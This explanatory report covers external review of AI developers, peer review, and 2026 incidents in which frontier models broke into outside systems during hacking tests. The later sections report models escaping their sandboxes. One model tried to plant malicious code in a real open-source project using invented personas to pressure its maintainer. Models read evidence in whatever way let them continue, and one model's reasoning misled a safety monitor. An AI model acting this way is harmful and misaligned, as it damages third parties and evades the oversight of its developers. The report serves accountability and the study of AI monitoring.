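METR published a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. This is a better reason than most, since anyone worried about a race would not want to publish details that could accelerate it. But the public still sees only part of the reasoning behind the conclusions. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion from it.

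The reviews show METR gaining access while the public's view of the evidence became more limited:

| METR's review | What METR worked from | What Anthropic removed from the review | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Nothing | Risk is low; three significant issues |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Non-public supplement and answers from an earlier review | Nothing | Risk is very low, but the report does not establish it |
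| Automated research, November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Most of the key evidence in the accompanying study | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the study and accepts that it had to be redacted, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. That would at least let someone other than Anthropic and METR weigh the evidence. A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had made a more general argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She contends that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for outsiders to verify companies' claims as an accountant verifies a balance sheet. Companies do not make standardised claims, and researchers have no settled way to test them. If the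 public hears only what trusted experts concluded, the field cannot develop better standards through debate.

### METR's independence

The value of METR's reviews depends on its willingness to embarrass the companies that give it access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small, it is too close to Anthropic, and it has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside.

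METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. It said publicly in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November that the company might have passed its own warning line. Both findings were inconvenient for Anthropic. Social ties could still affect which questions a reviewer thinks to ask, and outsiders would not notice if METR left some out.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It can publish a criticism, but it cannot make Anthropic gather better evidence or delay a release. Few other groups have the skill to do the same work, so a company that loses patience with METR would struggle to find an equally competent replacement, and the public would struggle to get a second opinion.

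METR also assesses other developers, and had used a similar checklist of assumptions to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5 before it reviewed the sabotage report. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside their developers' control. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Assessing four companies at once lets a reviewer compare them and makes it less dependent on the goodwill of any one of them.

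### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

Both companies found faults but no extreme failures. Anthropic reported that some of OpenAI's general-purpose models were more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse, while o3, a reasoning model, behaved as well as Claude or better in many tests. Most models from both companies sometimes flattered users or went along with their mistaken beliefs. OpenAI found that Claude was good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted. Claude often declined to answer when it was unsure of a fact, so it made fewer mistakes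 than OpenAI's models but was less helpful.

A competitor already employs people who know how to test a frontier model, and it has a commercial reason to look hard for faults. It also has a reason to go easy, because the other company is testing its models at the same time. Publishing both reviews on the same day makes retaliation harder, but the companies can still soften their criticism of each other.

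The tests also had practical limits. Each company knew how to get good results from its own models but had to guess with the other's, so a difference in scores could reflect the tester's inexperience. Neither examined the other's training records or unreleased models, and both had released newer models by the time the results appeared. The arrangement depended on goodwill between competitors. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow safety tests.

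The exchange was still worth doing because it took few resources and each company learned about faults that its own tests might have missed. It would be more useful if it happened regularly, included more companies and used tests chosen by a third party.

### Two committees judge the same papers

Peer review is less reliable than its reputation suggests. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS tested how consistent the conference's decisions were by having two independent committees review each of 882 papers, about a tenth of the submissions. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of the papers.

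That may sound tolerable, but most submissions are rejected, and committees can easily agree about those. Each committee accepted roughly 23% of its papers. Out of every 1,000 papers, then:

- each committee accepts about 230
- the two disagree about 230, of which the first accepts 115 and the second accepts the other 115
- both accept the remaining 115 of the first committee's 230

An accepted paper therefore had only about a 50% chance of acceptance by the other committee. Random selection would have made it 23%, so the committees agreed more often than chance. Rejections were more consistent. Of the 770 papers that one committee rejected, the other also rejected 655, or 85%. A smaller experiment at the same conference in 2014 found a similar rate of disagreement. NeurIPS submissions have since grown, from about 9,000 in 2021 to more than 21,000 in 2025, so its reviewers have probably not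 become more careful.

Whether a major conference accepted a company's safety paper is weak evidence of the paper's quality. But the experiment does not measure how often reviewers miss errors, because two committees can agree that a paper is sound and disagree about whether it is interesting enough to publish.

In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues tested how well peer reviewers catch errors. They planted nine major errors in each paper they sent to about 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On the first paper, the average reviewer found 2.6 of the nine, and training made little difference.

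More reviewers would catch more errors. If each independently has a 29% chance of noticing an error, three reviewers together have a 64% chance of catching it, and eight, the number who read the DeepSeek paper, have a 93% chance. The real figures are probably lower, because reviewers tend to miss the same subtle mistakes. METR is a single organisation whose staff discuss their work with one another, so they may also miss the same mistakes. Anthropic could test this by occasionally giving the same risk report to two groups that do not consult each other, as NeurIPS did with its papers.

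### Making review faster and stricter

The survey of Anthropic's staff would have been much better if the company had committed to a plan beforehand. Many medical researchers must register their plans, including the result that will count as success, before a trial starts. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of treatments for heart disease before and after this became normal practice in 2000. They reported that 17 of the 30 earlier trials found that the treatment worked, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Other things changed over the same period, but the most likely explanation for much of the drop is that researchers could no longer search their data for a favourable result and present it as the one they had been looking for.

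An AI company could similarly deposit a dated plan with an outside body before it finishes training a model. The plan would set out the test, the number of attempts, and the score that would trigger more safeguards. For a staff survey, it would also specify whether the company will question all respondents about their answers or none of them. The company should be free to depart from a plan that proves mistaken, as long as it discloses and explains the change.

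Publishing the reviews takes little effort, and METR already does it. METR (2026) published its reviews of both the 11 February version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and the revised version of 3 March. Readers can compare the reviews to see which objections Anthropic dealt with. Publication may make reviewers less willing to take part. When the *BMJ* told some reviewers that it might post their signed reports online, the quality of the reports did not change, but more people refused and those who accepted took longer.

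Paying reviewers could speed up reviews, but payment alone is not enough. When *Critical Care Medicine* offered some reviewers $250, their reports arrived only about a day sooner. *Biology Open* recruited a pool of paid reviewers in advance and reached first decisions in under a week on average, compared with more than a month for ordinary papers. A week would fit easily into the period before a major release. Companies should not pay their reviewers directly, for the same reasons they should not pay their auditors directly, but they could contribute to a fund run by a journal or a university.

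A fast reviewer also needs a paper that contains the essential facts. In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, a company should explain how a test relates to a particular threat, how it wrote and graded the questions, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, how people do on the same test, and how it drew its conclusion. If a company claimed that a score of 30% showed its model was safe but gave no scores for human experts, a reader with the checklist would quickly see that they were missing.

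Standards like this have a mixed record in medicine. Journals began adopting CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials, in the 1990s. Trials in journals that endorse it tend to be more fully reported, but many still leave out items because editors do not insist on them. California could make a checklist mandatory by adding it to the summaries that SB 53 already requires. A checklist would not fix a badly designed test, and companies would need to withhold some answers for security reasons, but it would provide the standardised claims that Cotra says are missing.

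Many AI researchers doubt that peer review is worth the effort. They post papers online as soon as they finish them and argue that thousands of readers will find errors faster than a few referees. For example, within two weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 harmful requests on the model, and it refused none of them. DeepSeek's peer-reviewed account of R1's safety appeared more than seven months later. In June 2025, Apple researchers posted a paper on the limits of reasoning models, and within about a week a critic had pointed out that some of the puzzles the models failed had no solution.

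Open posting seems to be faster, at least for papers that attract attention. A dull but important paper on measuring a biological risk may get no careful readers if it is only posted, whereas a journal editor has to find some. Companies can do both by posting a paper first and having it peer reviewed later.

Readers can only find errors in what a company has published, though. Outsiders could not have known that Anthropic's chain-of-thought claim was wrong, because the evidence was in its private training records. Nor could they have known that one employee had never answered the survey's main question. Open criticism works well for models that anyone can download and for papers that describe their methods in full. For the confidential evidence behind a risk report, the public depends on the few people the company has given access and on how much it allows them to disclose.

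## The 2026 break-ins by AI models and who held the companies to account

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Outside reviewers such as METR can only assess evidence that somebody has collected, and in several cases nobody seems to have noticed the break-in for months. No law clearly required the companies to announce the break-ins, but most did, and regulators and campaigners have since begun to use the companies' own statements against them.

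### What happened and who noticed

To measure how well a model can hack, testers switch off some of its safeguards and have it attack an imitation network, which is usually sealed off from the internet. OpenAI's models got out by exploiting flaws in the company's research systems, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Anthropic's models got online because of a mistake in an environment built by Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several developers. *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Irregular blamed the same fault for Meta's break-in. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Irregular was also testing Google's Gemini when that model entered three companies' systems. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the models it was testing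 access to the internet.

All the dates in the table are from 2026.

| Models and victims | When it happened | Who noticed first | Developer learned | Victims told | Government told | Public told | Legal duty to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face and others | From 9 July | Hugging Face | 19–20 July | Hugging Face by 21 July | EU, apparently after the public | 21 July | Not in California, according to the state; disputed in the EU |
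| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic | 23–24 July | From 27 July | Unclear | 30 July | Probably not in California; disputed in the EU |
| Anthropic: a fourth incident | January | Anthropic | August | By 9 September | Unclear | 9 September | Same |
| Google: three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 18 September | Same |
| Meta: one company | Unclear | Unclear | By 5 August | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Same |
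| Anthropic and OpenAI models in British tests | 25–28 July | AISI | By 4 August | GitHub before 4 August | AISI is part of the government | 4 August | No British law |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged suspicious activity in the company's own systems. Staff connected that activity to the intrusion on 20 July, 11 days after the models first entered an outside system.

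OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the break-ins. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw models reaching the internet without permission in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the models' activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders who handled the outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen, and testing resumed within days. The models then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

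OpenAI had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face.

Anthropic started looking for break-ins two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that had found three break-ins by the next day. In one, the model had reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. The two victims Anthropic could contact at first had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic found a fourth case in August, when staff gathering records for METR realised that the first search had missed some test runs with internet access.

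AISI was the quickest to notice. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team spotted unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within about an hour. In 10 of 122 test runs, models had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI had not been watching the tests live, and it admits that it was slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, which suggests that a government tester also needs someone to check its safety.

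Google confirmed its break-ins only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. By then it was one of the last leading developers without a disclosed lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, TechSpot accused Google of keeping quiet for months. Google may not have known for all of that time, since Anthropic wrote that Irregular, the testing contractor, was unaware of the fault in its own tests until late July. But Irregular knew by late July, and Meta confirmed its case within nine days of Anthropic's warning to Irregular. If testing contractors had to report such faults to a regulator, one report might have revealed the break-ins by three developers' models.

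### Explanations that changed

In July Anthropic described its incidents as mainly an operational failure. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, so the models assumed that real targets were part of the exercise. Six weeks later Anthropic partly withdrew this explanation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original test, adding stronger hints that the targets were real. The model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue.

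In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that the problem was this serious.

Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself and publishing the record of the Mythos 5 run, but for six weeks the victims and the public had only the more flattering explanation. Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR, whose staff can see confidential records and interview employees. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own report on OpenAI's models the same day OpenAI published its technical report. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, which Hugging Face could not have discovered from its own logs.

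### OpenAI's pauses

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its report on 26 August. Under OpenAI's new rules, software must monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or tests. When the software raises one of its most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

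A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes further rules. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. A model must also pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

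The second escape shows that the August changes were not enough. The pauses are still important evidence that a leading developer can voluntarily stop work on its best models, even while its competitors continue. OpenAI said the pauses significantly set back its research.

However, OpenAI decided when to stop and when to restart. The 30-minute rule is specific enough that a violation would be clear, but only to the company's own staff. OpenAI (2026) said in July that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the break-in and receiving regular briefings. This is evidence that the committee was involved afterwards, but not that it influenced the tests beforehand.

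### What the reporting laws missed

Pho reported that California placed the Hugging Face break-in below SB 53's reporting threshold. The other incidents would probably have fallen below it too, since none is known to have injured anyone. Google's duty to report in Europe is less clear. If the EU's code of practice, which Google signed, covers models being tested, and if the May break-ins counted as serious, Google may have had to report them to the AI Office long before September, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

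State attorneys general could act without a law on AI incidents, using their general powers to demand records that OpenAI had not published. A group of Republican attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in late August. California sued the company in November. But these officials were reacting to a public announcement, and could not have acted on a break-in that OpenAI kept secret.

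### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September, the day after the White House accord. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) calls it the first major American regulatory action after the incidents.

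Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays her source's statement that each ran to more than 50 pages. The subpoenas asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC reportedly plans to question top executives and to send demands to other AI organisations. A subpoena is not an accusation, but these documents would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what their own staff knew.

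Under the FTC's policy on deception, which dates from 1983, it must prove three things:

- The company made a claim, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead.
- Customers acting reasonably would have understood the claim in that misleading way.
- The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what customers bought or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that a customer lost money. This makes deception easier to prove than securities fraud.

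Suppose a company's website tells business customers, "We monitor every test of our most capable models, and stop any test in which a model reaches the internet." According to its internal log, staff saw a model online in June and let the test continue. The log would be evidence only of poor judgement if the company hadn't made that promise, but because it did, the log is evidence that it misled its customers. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, since a company would hardly advertise something that it thought nobody cared about. That presumption would count against the company if it argued that customers choose a model for its price and quality and don't care how the developer tests it.

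A vague statement about caring for safety would be as little use to the FTC as it is to investors.

The FTC has used this method for years against companies that broke privacy promises. In 2014 Snapchat settled charges that it had told users their messages would disappear, although recipients had simple ways to save them. It paid no fine but had to accept outside monitoring for 20 years. A company's first case often ends this way, and a Supreme Court decision in 2021 made it harder for the FTC to recover money for customers. The large penalties come when a company violates a settlement. Facebook agreed to one in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

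A similar settlement could turn an AI company's voluntary promise into a binding order, with fines for breaking it. The order should let the FTC choose the outside firm that assesses the company's compliance. Facebook's 2012 settlement required regular outside assessments, and Facebook hired the accountants PwC to do them. PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively from 2015 to 2017, a period in which Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' data.

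### The risk that companies promise less

FTC cases, like SB 53, could encourage companies to make vaguer commitments. The company in the example could delete its sentence about monitoring, or promise only "appropriate steps". Many privacy policies have become similarly vague, reserving broad rights for the company and promising customers little.

There are two partial remedies. SB 53 and the EU's rules prevent the largest developers from staying silent. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, whatever the company promised. To do so, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the benefits do not outweigh. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC use this power against the hotel group Wyndham over poor data security.

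Unfairness would be harder to prove for the 2026 break-ins. The victims could not have avoided a test they knew nothing about, but the known damage was limited, and the companies would argue that testing models for dangerous skills benefits everyone. The FTC could reply that leaving the test unmonitored added nothing to that benefit.

### Public Citizen's lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and, Claims Journal reported that month, cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

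Private plaintiffs can sue under California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. That would normally be a serious obstacle for a campaign group, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it had to spend resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. The plaintiffs would still have to persuade a judge to halt much of an industry over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. A narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking skills without live monitoring, would be easier to justify and enforce. If the suit survives long enough, it could force the companies to hand over internal documents, even if it eventually fails.

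The leaders' warnings are useful evidence that the companies knew about the danger. They are weaker evidence of how large it is, since Dario Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is an opinion that other experts dispute. Using the warnings in court could also discourage executives from speaking openly about risks, because plaintiffs could quote them. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a warning as proof of what a company knew, while requiring independent evidence of the risk itself.

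### Break-ins that nobody found

All these investigations concern incidents that somebody noticed and made public. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four break-ins it now knows about. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but Anthropic searched its own records with its own model. In a separate check, some of its new monitoring software failed to flag the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's written reasoning led the software to treat the targets as simulated.

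The number of incidents each company has disclosed is also no basis for ranking them, because it depends partly on how much the company searched. Anthropic reported more cases than Meta after searching a very large number of records, and a developer that never searched would have nothing to report.

An outside body could measure how much these searches miss by planting fake break-ins in a company's records, as researchers planted errors in papers for the *BMJ*'s reviewers. Suppose it planted 100 and the company's search found 60 of them, along with three real break-ins. If the real ones were about as hard to spot as the fakes, there would be about five in total, and the company would have reason to keep looking for the other two.
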